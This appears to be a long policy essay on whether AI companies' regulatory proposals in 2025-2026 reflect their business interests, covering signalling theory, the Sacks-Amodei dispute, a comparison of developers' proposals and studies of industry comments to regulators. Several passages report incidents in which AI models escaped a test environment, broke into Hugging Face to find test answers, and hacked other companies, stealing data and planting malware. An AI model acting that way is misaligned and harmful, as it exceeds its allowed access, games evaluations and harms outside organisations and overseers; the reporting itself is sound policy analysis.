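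Unravelling also fails when the listener does not know what the speaker knows, as *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* explains. Suppose half of the developers never ran the safety test, and outsiders cannot tell which ones. Customers then cannot assume the worst about a developer that publishes no score. In the example above, unravelling stops at about 41, and any developer that scored lower can withhold its score and pass for one that never ran the test.

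In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a contractor had mistakenly put one of the company's test environments online some months earlier, and that Anthropic's models had then hacked three other companies. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield 2026) reports that Anthropic found out only when it reviewed its records after a similar disclosure by OpenAI. Until then it was silent because it did not know, so even a very sceptical observer could not have inferred the break-ins from its silence.

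Disclosure is more useful for checking claims about risks than claims about remedies. A company can show an auditor its test results, but it has no document proving that licensing will work better than liability. It can, however, choose which comparisons to present. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a furnace salesman who shows customers a chart in which one model has a lower lifetime cost. The chart may be accurate, but a careful customer will ask which other furnaces the salesman could have included. A legislator can likewise ask a developer which remedies it considered and rejected.

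### Opposed advocates

Courts handle interested testimony by hearing from both sides. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed in 2001 that, in a cheap-talk model with two informed experts, consulting the second expert always helps if the two have opposing biases and never helps if they are biased in the same direction. By this reasoning, a government learned little more from Anthropic and OpenAI both calling for rules in September 2026 than it would have from one company's call, at least on questions where their interests coincide. It would learn more from a developer of open-weight models, because such developers have the most to lose from some of those rules.

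Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue in *Advocates* that opposed parties are also useful for gathering evidence. An investigator whose reward depends on changing the decision is not rewarded for finding evidence on both sides, because the two findings cancel out. Two advocates with opposite causes each have a reason to look for evidence that supports their own side.

In AI policy, the advocates with the most money are often companies, and companies that disagree about licensing may all dislike strict liability. A debate among them would never include the case for it. Outside critics also know less than developers do. They can point out a flaw in a developer's argument, but cannot easily produce the internal test result that would refute it.

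### Costly signals

Actions can be more convincing than words if they would be too expensive for someone whose message was false. Let B be the benefit of being believed. An action separates honest speakers from dishonest ones if:

cost to an honest speaker < B < cost to a dishonest speaker

A car warranty, for example, costs a manufacturer much less if its cars are reliable.

AI developers point to several expensive actions. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), Amodei writes that Anthropic gave up significant short-term revenue by restricting sales to companies under Chinese control. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its models hacked Hugging Face. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) judged that Anthropic's campaign for regulation would not help the company in Trump's Washington but might help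 it recruit safety-focused researchers.

A costly action is a good signal only if it costs more when the message is false. A two-week pause costs a company about the same whether its executives fear catastrophe or want to reassure investors. Outsiders also do not know how much a company gains from being believed, and the gain may be enormous if it is about to sell shares. Refusing Chinese customers is somewhat better evidence that Anthropic acts on its stated concerns. But Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so the refusal could serve its interests in the long run.

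Expensive actions also tend to be better evidence that a developer believes in a danger than that its proposed remedy would work. An executive who stops a training run probably believes there is a danger, but a legislator can infer little from that belief about whether embedded evaluators would work better than a licensing agency.

### When pointing to interest is fair

Critics who point to a developer's profits are often told that they are attacking the speaker instead of the argument. Logicians call this error the circumstantial ad hominem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of industrialists whose studies show that pollution from their factories is within legal limits. People may reject the studies as self-serving even though they could be sound. The closely related genetic fallacy is judging a claim by its origin when the origin has no bearing on whether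 the claim is true.

The source of a proposal often bears on its credibility. Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, says that attacks on a speaker's credibility are often reasonable, as when a lawyer cross-examines a witness. Walton's version of the circumstantial ad hominem concerns hypocrisy more than profit. For example, a parent who smokes tells a child not to, and the child answers, "So much for your argument against smoking!" The child can fairly suggest that the parent may be insincere, but it would be a fallacy to conclude that smoking is harmless, because the parent could produce a diseased lung as evidence of the harm.

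Walton gives four questions for testing such an attack. Is there really an inconsistency? Can the speaker explain it? Does the argument depend on the speaker's credibility? And does the critic conclude that the speaker deserves less trust, or that the claim is false?

Developers that warn about AI while building it face an accusation of inconsistency, much like a parent who smokes but tells a child not to. Amodei answers that abstaining would leave the technology to less careful people. Similarly, the parent might answer that nicotine is addictive, which is another reason not to start. Amodei's answer could remove the inconsistency.

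Walton's question about whether an argument depends on the arguer's credibility is probably the most useful for policy. If Amodei cites a published investigation, readers can examine it, and his shares in Anthropic have no bearing on whether it is accurate. His interests do matter when he forecasts what models will do within a year on the basis of private experience, because readers are then relying on his judgement. Most policy essays mix both kinds of claim, so readers have to sort them sentence by sentence.

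If a recommendation would otherwise raise a reader's confidence in a proposal from 50 to 80 percent, learning that the adviser would profit can justify raising it only to 57 percent. Lowering it to 20 percent requires a further reason, such as evidence that the developer favours rules because they are ineffective. It is also a mistake to reject a developer's data because of its financial interest when an independent laboratory has already confirmed them.

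### David Sacks's charge against Anthropic

The best-known accusation of this kind began with *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a talk that Jack Clark published as an essay. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who ran its policy work, called the inner complexity of AI systems "inherently very scary". According to Axios's summary, he argued that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity.

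David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman sided with Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

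Amodei replied on 21 October 2025 that California's SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also said that Anthropic preferred a national standard to state laws. It had opposed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws because the proposal offered no federal alternative, and the Senate had removed the freeze by 99 votes to 1.

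The exemption for start-ups is good evidence against the claim that Anthropic supported SB 53 to crush them, because a company with that aim would have wanted the law to cover them. The argument that Anthropic wants start-ups to succeed because they are its customers is weaker. Anthropic could want start-ups that build applications on Claude to succeed while wanting those that train competing models to fail. The exemption may also have been a minor concession, given Stigler's finding that politics tends to favour small firms anyway. Nor does it address the possibility that Anthropic wanted a moderate law in order to avoid a harsher one.

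Sacks claimed that Anthropic would profit from regulation, that it was exaggerating the danger to get it, and that the resulting laws were bad. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the other two. Regulatory capture also requires a policy outcome against the public interest, so Sacks would have to show what the public lost from a law that made the largest developers publish their safety protocols.

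Sacks also has interests. Axios asked whether it was hypocritical of him to accuse others of regulatory capture when he and several colleagues came from wealthy parts of the technology industry. An investor's claim that regulation hurts start-ups deserves as much skepticism as a developer's claim that regulation protects the public, and as much consideration, because it could be true.

David Sacks and Dario Amodei resumed their argument in August 2026. Sacks warned that a regulatory agency would leave models queuing for approval and handicap the United States against China (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Amodei said that Anthropic tried "very hard" to write proposals that slowed frontier companies and gave smaller competitors an advantage. In July, he had called for mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with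 an exemption for less capable models from start-ups and universities (Quartz, 2026). A start-up that built a highly capable open model would still need to have it tested, so his proposals do not favour every small company.

Kahn thought Sacks was offering a false choice. Restaurants in San Francisco must follow food-safety rules, which large chains probably find easier, yet the city has more than 3,000 restaurants. Diners are also better off with the rules. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist. It is less helpful for judging how much regulation frontier AI can bear, since opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model.

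### Support for the risk claim from other sources

Evidence about the danger comes from recorded incidents, academic researchers and staff who have resigned, as well as from the developers' warnings. The dispute over the developers' motives therefore matters much less than it would if their warnings were the only evidence.

Many researchers outside the leading companies take the risk seriously. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Most respondents would not gain from Anthropic's preferred regulations. But the survey measures opinions about the future, and most of the people invited did not answer. It also predates the current models by several generations.

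An employee who resigns and speaks out gives up more than a company that makes a self-interested proposal. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he gave up a well-paid job and, as ABC News reported, called for a pause in development, which would have hurt his former employer more than embedded evaluators would. This is good evidence that he was sincere but weaker evidence that he is right, because people can give up a great deal for a mistaken belief. Former employees also disagree with one another. Sarah Shoker, formerly of OpenAI, complains that such warnings draw attention away from present harms.

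Incidents are the strongest of the three kinds of evidence because they do not depend on anyone's forecast. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment by exploiting an unknown software flaw, then broken into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic's models stole data from one of the three companies they entered and planted malware in another. These events show that current models can get past poor containment and harm outside organizations. They are much weaker evidence that AI could cause human extinction, which involves abilities and failures on a different scale.

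The evidence from incidents is only partly independent of the developers. Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public knows about these incidents because the companies chose to reveal them, and that no outside institution would otherwise have found them. This is slightly overstated, since Hugging Face's security team noticed the intrusion itself and could have reported it, but nobody detected Anthropic's break-ins when they happened. A company that chooses which failures to publish can make the danger look larger or smaller, and outsiders do not know how many incidents are missing.

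The people behind these sources have interests too. Sacks has dismissed calls for a slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The underlying point is reasonable, because researchers who study catastrophic risk get grants, jobs and attention if others take it seriously. Some of the money is linked to the developers. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, also co-founded research institutes devoted to existential risk. Former employees of the developers may still own shares. Evaluators such as METR need the companies' permission to test unreleased models. Freedman and Hadfield use the July incidents to argue for the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would license independent verification organisations and create a market for their work.

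These ties justify some discount, but excluding every source with an interest would leave none, not even those who call the danger a hoax. It matters more whether the sources share the same interest. Suppose each of three sources is 1.5 times as likely to warn of a danger if it is real as if it is not. One warning would raise a listener's estimate that the danger is real from 50 to 60 percent, and three independent warnings would raise it to 77 percent. An academic who wants a grant, a former employee who wants a pause and a company whose systems were hacked have fairly different reasons to speak. They may still read the same papers and share the same friends, so their warnings would not be fully independent and the figure would be somewhat lower.

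The outside sources disagree much more about what to do. Coxon wanted development to stop, while Freedman and Hadfield want licensed verifiers. None of the incidents shows which of them has the right remedy, or whether Amodei does.

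## Developers' 2026 proposals compared with their business interests

The largest AI developers disagree about remedies and make their money in different ways. If commercial interest shapes what they ask for, their proposals should differ along the same lines as their businesses. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the main policy statements of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Microsoft's statement dates from 2023, when models were far weaker, so it is weak evidence of what the company wants now.

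### What the companies sell

Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that they run on their own servers. They lose sales when a release is delayed or when a free model is nearly as good as theirs. Google and Microsoft have other large businesses, including cloud services that rent computing power to other developers. Meta earns its money from advertising and uses its models to power Instagram and Facebook, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It can afford to give a model away because few of its customers pay for one.

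Given these facts, one would expect each company to favour rules it already meets and to oppose any regulatory power to delay its products. All five sell in every US state, so they would probably all want federal law to preempt state AI laws. Companies that sell closed models would probably want limits on open-weight models, but Meta probably would not.

The table compares these expectations with the positions Pielemeier and colleagues collected, with some corrections from the companies' own documents. "Fits" means the position suits the company's business, and "against" means it does not. "No test" means the company has interests on both sides or has taken no clear position.

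| Company | Blocking releases | Outside audits | Transparency | Preemption | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An agency could halt releases after listed violations. No test | Required, perhaps with evaluators assigned at random. Fits | Safety plans, risk reports twice a year, incident reports. Fits | Narrow, and only after a strong federal law. Against | No special rule. Against |
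| OpenAI | Required federal testing; silent on power to halt. Fits | Required. No test | Safety plans and incident reports. Fits | Yes, once a federal framework exists. Fits | No extra rules; signed the open-weights letter. Against |
| Google | Developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body. Fits | Annual, by established audit firms. Fits | No separate duty to publish. No test | No explicit position. No test | Endorses them. No test |
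| Microsoft (2023) | Licences for models and data centres. Fits | Testing as part of licensing. Fits | Annual reports. No test | No explicit position. No test | Sees a tension between security and openness. No test |
| Meta | Rejects review before release. Fits | None. Fits | Says little. Fits | No explicit position. No test | Strongly in favour. Fits |

### Power to stop a release

Of the developers, Anthropic proposes the strongest powers to block releases. Its Advanced AI Framework, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), describes an agency that could fine a developer, bar it from releasing more models until it corrects a violation and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

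Pielemeier and colleagues describe this as an explicit power to block a release, but Anthropic's wording is more tentative. Anthropic lists the remedies under "possible approaches" and suggests that policymakers could start with something lighter. Under one optional safeguard, the agency could not act on its own assessment of risk, only on listed violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or a finding by the developer or its evaluator that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. Another would require the agency to go to court. These limits are sensible protections against arbitrary government action, which Anthropic has had particular reason to fear since its dispute with the Department of War.

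By the end of November, Amodei had gone further, proposing that government be able to block internal training runs as well as releases, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*. He also wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Parekh reports that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The difference between 14 days and 60 is what one would expect from a company that will accept a long delay only if its rivals must too. Amodei openly gives this reason, which is reasonable.

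Anthropic's interest in such a rule is hard to determine. Karpf points out that the company is winning the AI race, and a leader can gain from a rule that keeps every company in its current position. But a leader also has the most revenue to lose from a late release. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent on the morning of the announcement, so investors apparently did not think the delay would be expensive, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. A six-week delay is also small compared with the company's recent acceleration. Earlier in November, a group had found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

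Amodei's preferred method of pacing is easier to connect to his company's finances. In September he raised the possibility of either limiting the computing power used for research into new capabilities or banning models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards. He now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. Parekh observes that a limit on computing power would directly reduce demand for chips, while thresholds would not. A limit might also leave Anthropic paying for computing power it had ordered but could not use as planned.

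OpenAI asks for testing without saying what should happen if a model fails. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) calls on Congress to require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate the most capable models. Pielemeier and colleagues found nothing in the agenda on whether the centre could halt a release. In its notes on OpenAI's more detailed blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the company had specified preemption far more fully than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors the system would depend on.

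Google would have developers certify their own models before releasing anything "significantly more capable". Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, rejects review before release and warns that the United States could lose its lead if releases were delayed by even a month. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that he would instead have Meta's independent directors approve safety criteria for releases. Both plans leave the release decision with the company or people close to it. Zuckerberg does offer to show the government partly trained models, which would let officials see a model earlier than they would under most testing schemes.

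Microsoft's 2023 proposal that the government license both models and data centres comes closest to the control over entry that Stigler described. Few companies could build a licensed data centre, and Microsoft rents out space in its own. However, the government could also have refused Microsoft a licence.

### Audits and disclosure

Anthropic would require every covered developer to engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage. The evaluator would see unredacted risk reports and could publish its disagreements. Anthropic already works with outside evaluators, so most of this would require little change from it. But it also warns against "evaluator shopping", in which companies pick the least demanding evaluator, and offers random assignment and pooled funding as possible remedies. Random assignment would prevent Anthropic from choosing its own evaluator, which suggests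 that it wants more than a reassuring certificate.

One of Anthropic's security proposals has an obvious commercial use. Anthropic wants official channels through which developers can report "distillation attacks", in which someone trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. Distillation can copy a model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards, but it also lets others copy the product that Anthropic sells.

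In July, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, set out the company's plan for the states, which consists of a published safety framework, incident reports and independent audits (Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). OpenAI sent Congress a similar list. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* objects that large developers already do everything on that list, while a smaller company would need a new department to comply. But Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asks Congress to apply the rules only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier. The objection, which reflects the theory of raising rivals' costs, would be persuasive only if a final bill lowered that threshold to cover smaller companies.

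Even so, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, a critic of OpenAI, said in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* that he was pleasantly surprised when the company endorsed mandatory audits in Illinois. The table marks this endorsement as "no test" because self-interest could lead a company either to support audits to head off something worse or to oppose them to save money.

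Under Google's proposal, auditors would begin by checking whether a company had followed its own stated process, so a developer with a weak process could pass. Pielemeier and colleagues found no mention of external audits in Meta's essay.

### Preemption and liability

Anthropic's position on preemption is the hardest to explain by self-interest. Anthropic says Congress should not override state law unless it passes a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. Even then, preemption should cover only the functions Congress has expressly taken over. Developers that obeyed the federal rules would get no immunity and no presumption against liability in state courts. Immunity would be very valuable to Anthropic, whose prospectus lists losses too large to insure as a risk.

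Anthropic may give up little by defending state powers, since Congress seems unlikely to abolish them and the Senate had already rejected a freeze on state AI laws. This argument is weaker for liability, because Anthropic could have asked for a safe harbour as part of a strong federal law, as companies in other industries have done, but instead asked Congress not to grant one.

OpenAI's position has changed more. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the company proposed "liability protections including preemption" of state rules on frontier model security for companies that voluntarily let the government review their models. By the summer of 2026 it supported state safety laws and wanted preemption only after Congress had created a comprehensive framework. Lehane calls this approach "reverse federalism", in which states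 pass similar laws until they amount to a national standard that Congress can adopt. In September he endorsed four more California bills, including some that OpenAI had earlier declined to support, and said the company had changed its position because of a jump in its models' abilities.

The legal outlook had also changed, as California and New York had since passed laws and Congress was deadlocked. A company that expects state laws whatever it does will prefer them to be similar, and Politico describes OpenAI's aim as state laws that the industry can accept. Lehane also warns states against "mission creep" into national security and highly technical reviews. He wants federal testing to prevent harm beforehand "rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward". Prevention is a good aim, but a developer facing large lawsuits would also prefer it to accountability. The Next Web adds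 that OpenAI had said nothing about the Florida attorney general's proposal for criminal sanctions against AI companies.

### Open-weight models and the July letter

Anthropic's framework has no separate rule for open-weight models in its section on developers' obligations, but one of the framework's remedies would affect them more than closed models. An agency could order a company to restrict access to a model already in use, and a developer that had published the weights could not comply. Any judgment about whether Anthropic sought stricter treatment of open-weight models in private depends on a leaked draft bill.

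In July 2026 several companies signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter in favour of open weights. Lehane confirms that OpenAI signed, and Pielemeier and colleagues record that Google joined. They mention no signature from Anthropic, Microsoft or Meta, but they also omit OpenAI's, so a company's absence from their chart doesn't show that it declined. If Anthropic did decline, the reason could be its closed-model business or a concern that releases are irreversible.

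OpenAI's signature is more surprising, since free models compete with the ones it sells. Lehane writes that frontier safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name", and that most open models compete on cost, control and speed of response rather than at the frontier. That could be a reason for OpenAI not to fear them, though competition on cost still pushes its prices down. Signing also commits OpenAI to little, since it would still apply frontier rules to any open model that became capable enough.

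Google's cloud business gains from open models because its customers can run them, but Google's own closed models must compete with them. Its endorsement is therefore weak evidence of its motives.

Openness is both a principle and a market position for Meta. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argues that society will be safer if everyone can direct superintelligence than if a few institutions control it. He also complains that most other developers build AI for companies and governments, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI*. Meta sells mainly to advertisers who want to reach individuals, so promoting individual empowerment suits its business.

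Meta has not applied that philosophy consistently. Earlier in 2026 it withheld the weights of its Muse Spark model on safety grounds, and in August it promised to open a version of it. Griffin and Wagner (2026), in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, write that Meta had championed open models for years, then changed course after its Llama models underwhelmed Silicon Valley. The timing is consistent with Meta publishing models when doing so helps it catch up, but also with Meta needing a few months to make a model safe enough to publish.

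One of Zuckerberg's positions conflicts with Meta's immediate interest. He opposes restricting foreign open models (Fortune, 2026), although a ban would remove the Chinese competitors of Meta's own models. He instead asks the government to help American developers by loosening restrictions on the data they may train on (WDEZ), which would lower Meta's costs.

### The antitrust exemption

Competition law complicates any plan for developers to slow down together. In the United States, rivals who agree to limit output usually break antitrust law, because customers get less choice and higher prices. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Critics took this as a request for an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse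 and propose a way to structure safety talks until the federal government provides better leadership.

The leading developers would probably benefit from an antitrust exemption. They would spend less on racing each other, and a challenger would find it harder to overtake companies that had agreed on how fast the frontier should move. Karpf notes that Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, both responded favourably to Amodei's plan. But the public could also benefit, because current antitrust law makes it risky for companies to agree to slow down together.

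The risk to competition depends largely on what the companies discuss. They could share reports of dangerous behaviour, or methods for detecting it, without limiting competition very much. An agreement on how quickly to improve their products would be closer to an ordinary cartel. An antitrust exemption confined to safety, with officials present, a public record and an expiry date, would be harder to abuse than a general one.

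Amodei's November proposal would make an exemption less necessary. If an agency set the thresholds by law, each developer would have to obey them separately, without any agreement between the companies. OpenAI's proposal of the same day depends more on agreement. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want AI developers to agree on the limits and require new safeguards before each step up. Parekh notes that they name no government role and no means of enforcement. Such a plan would leave competitors to settle the pace among themselves.

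### The companies and investors that allege capture

The harshest criticism of the exemption came from Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the competing AI company Cohere. His *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* (2026) calls the leading developers a cartel. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them.

Gomez offers two precedents. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave three credit-rating firms official status without publishing criteria for how others could get it. The firms were paid by the companies whose bonds they rated, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. In 1985 European carmakers obtained an exemption from competition law after arguing that cars were so complex and safety-critical that manufacturers should control who sold and serviced them.

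The comparison with rating agencies is a good warning about evaluators that developers choose and pay. It applies less well to Anthropic's framework, which calls for published standards for evaluators, government or pooled funding, and rules against developers shopping around for an evaluator. The comparison with carmakers fits the antitrust exemption more closely, because carmakers also used a real safety concern to argue for less competition.

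Cohere's argument also serves its business interests. It sells AI to banks, telecommunications companies and defence ministries, and offers to run its models on customers' own premises. These customers care about official standards, so Cohere could lose contracts under rules written by its rivals, even if the law exempted it. Its opposition is therefore weak evidence, as is Anthropic's support. Gomez's complaint about participation gets some support from The Next Web, which reports that the rules for reviewing frontier models are secret and that the companies that have read them are the incumbents.

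Hanley and Rao sell no models, so their agreement with Gomez about the exemption is stronger evidence than a second competitor's would be. Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) also separates the proposal from its proposer. It accepts the case for decentralised AI but calls Meta's Zuckerberg the last person anyone should trust to deliver it.

Chip suppliers and investors such as David Sacks also hold positions that suit their business interests. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has disagreed with Amodei all year about China and open models, according to Parekh. Nvidia sells to anyone who trains or runs a model, so it gains from more developers in more countries. On the day Anthropic published its framework, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that the company was trying to lock in its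 dominance, and accusations this predictable are weak evidence about the framework.

### Why a good fit proves little

Of the 25 entries in the table, 13 fit the company's interest, three conflict with it, and nine can't be used to test whether interest drives the proposals. The 13 make up 81 percent of the 16 usable entries. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company has many interests and an analyst can choose among them after seeing what the company proposed.

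If any single interest, such as lower compliance costs, would fit a randomly chosen position half the time, an analyst who can choose between two independent interests will find a fit 75 percent of the time. With three to choose from, the figure is 88 percent. A score of 81 percent is therefore about what chance would produce.

OpenAI's call for mandatory rules in September shows how easily a critic can find a self-interested motive for a proposal. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) mentions that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, so a critic can say that it wanted to reassure investors. If OpenAI had opposed the rules, the same critic could have said that it was protecting its profits before the sale. Even the entries marked "against" can be explained this way. OpenAI may have signed the open-weights letter to gain support in Congress,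 and Anthropic may defend state laws to please the safety researchers it wants to hire.

Only predictions made before the companies' positions were public avoid this problem. The expectations behind the table came from general theory, but they were formed afterward. Calvin's surprise at OpenAI is more informative because he had evidently expected something else.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. The new Congress will provide better tests of whether profit decides these companies' positions. If it does, OpenAI and Google can be expected to resist any power to stop a training run, Meta to stop publishing its best models if it takes the lead, and Anthropic to accept broad preemption in exchange for the testing rules it wants. If Anthropic opposed a bill that offered it those rules along with immunity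 from state lawsuits, that would be much stronger evidence of its motives than anything in its framework.

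## Studies of industry influence in comments, hearings, news and spending

A company's proposals show what it wants, but not how hard it pushes or whether anyone listens. Researchers have tried to find out by counting the sources companies cite to regulators, the witnesses senators call, the tactics journalists report, and the money that goes to lobbyists and election campaigns. Most studied the technology industry as a whole, so their results are better evidence about the usual direction of industry pressure than about any one developer.

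### What policy experts feared in 2024

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with people who worked or had worked for Congress, and the rest were with people at universities, think tanks and similar organisations in the United States and Europe. The researchers did not approach anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models, so the interviews reflect outsiders' views of the industry.

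Most of the experts feared that industry would end up with weak rules or none. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, self-regulation, and laws that put duties on the businesses using a model but not on its developer. Only three experts mentioned companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted it. One said that developers had no such aim yet because they had not turned their models into successful products, which is no longer true. The other thought that legal barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run cost billions of dollars. This is a better argument, but it leaves out cheaper open-weight models, which can take customers from the leading developers without matching their best systems.

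Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US policy. Their answer is hard to interpret because no American or European government was enforcing rules for general-purpose AI at the time, and many interviewees expected capture to result in an absence of rules.

Wei and colleagues also showed the experts a list of channels of influence and asked which mattered. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider. A company can do this by publishing its own safety policy, which then becomes the starting point for a law. Experts named direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10, and donations and gifts in only 4. The counts show how often experts thought a channel was important, not how much it changed policy, and the list may have prompted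 some of the answers.

In nine interviews, participants also named the selective release of information as a channel of influence. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details because they have more figures than officials do and can produce new ones more easily.

### Evidence in written comments

If companies influence policy by knowing more than officials, their written comments to regulators should show it. US agencies generally must publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone and consider them before finalizing it. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has warned of "information capture", in which well-resourced companies gain an advantage by submitting more technical material than others can match.

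*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for industry influence in 40 federal dockets, the public files that agencies open when they propose a rule or ask for information. The researchers searched the Federal Register for AI terms and kept dockets that were mainly about AI and had led to a published government response. The dockets drew 13,698 comments. The researchers excluded comments shorter than two pages, near-identical letters from mass campaigns, and appendices, which left 2,664. Individuals had written about 80 percent of the comments under two pages.

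The researchers then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, to extract the citations. In a sample the researchers had marked by hand, it found 81 to 90 percent of the citations, depending on their format, and at least 80 percent of what it extracted was correct. These errors would distort the comparison between groups only if they were more common in one group's comments than in another's.

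The researchers compared the groups with a regression that controls for comment length, and accounts for organisations that comment repeatedly and dockets that attract more citations than others. They estimate that a business comment of typical length cites about four sources. The other figures in the second column are calculated from their ratios.

| Commenter | Sources in a comment of typical length | All sources, relative to business | Research articles, relative to business | Legal sources, relative to business |
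|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Individual | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Government | 8.6 | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Civil society | 9.3 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| University | 9.6 | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2 |

The margins of error are wide, and the true ratio for universities' research articles could plausibly be anywhere from 4.6 to 14.6. Chance could explain three of the ratios above 1: those for trade associations' research articles, governments' legal sources and universities' legal sources.

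In these dockets, companies cited less technical material than other commenters did, and less of the formal literature. If they had been overwhelming regulators with technical material, they would have cited more of both. Tran and colleagues therefore find little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through comments alone, but they also point out that industry has a large advantage over other groups in the press, in lobbying and in congressional hearings.

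Trade associations cite more than three times as many legal sources as businesses do. Tran and colleagues suspect that companies write informally and leave the law to the associations that represent them. If so, a count of companies' own comments would understate the legal sources the industry supplies. Including the associations would not change the finding about research, because they cite hardly more of it than businesses do.

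A more serious problem is that citations are a poor measure of what a developer knows. A developer's advantage comes mostly from unpublished facts, such as internal test results, which it can include in a comment without citing anything. An agency that cannot check these claims may depend on the company more than it would if the comment cited many sources.

The choice of dockets could also hide some influence. Tran and colleagues included only dockets that had produced a government response, a sensible way to find consultations that officials took seriously. But if companies had persuaded an agency to drop a subject, the docket on that subject would not be in the sample.

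#### Who cites their own work

Food companies' comments on public health policy cite the companies' own evidence unusually often, so Tran and colleagues expected the same of businesses commenting on AI. They counted a citation as a self-citation if the cited work had an author from the commenter's organisation. About half of business comments contained at least one self-citation, a share not reliably different from that of other groups.

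Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations, an average of 55 each. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations or coalitions. On this evidence, the risk that a regulator will hear mainly from people who cite themselves comes from particular organisations rather than from business in general.

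When businesses did cite their own research, 64 percent of those citations went to preprints, papers posted before peer review. The share was 49 percent for civil society groups and 38 percent for universities. The business figure comes from only 117 self-citations, and Tran and colleagues present it as a lead for further study. Preprints are also normal in AI. They made up 42 percent of all citations to research, and 44 percent of the preprints that commenters cited have since appeared in a peer-reviewed venue.

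Tran and colleagues found that universities' own work made up 40 percent of the research universities cited, compared with 16 percent for businesses. These figures do not support the suggestion in their discussion that business commenters refer to their own research most often, which they say might be a form of information capture.

#### Issue advocates and honest brokers

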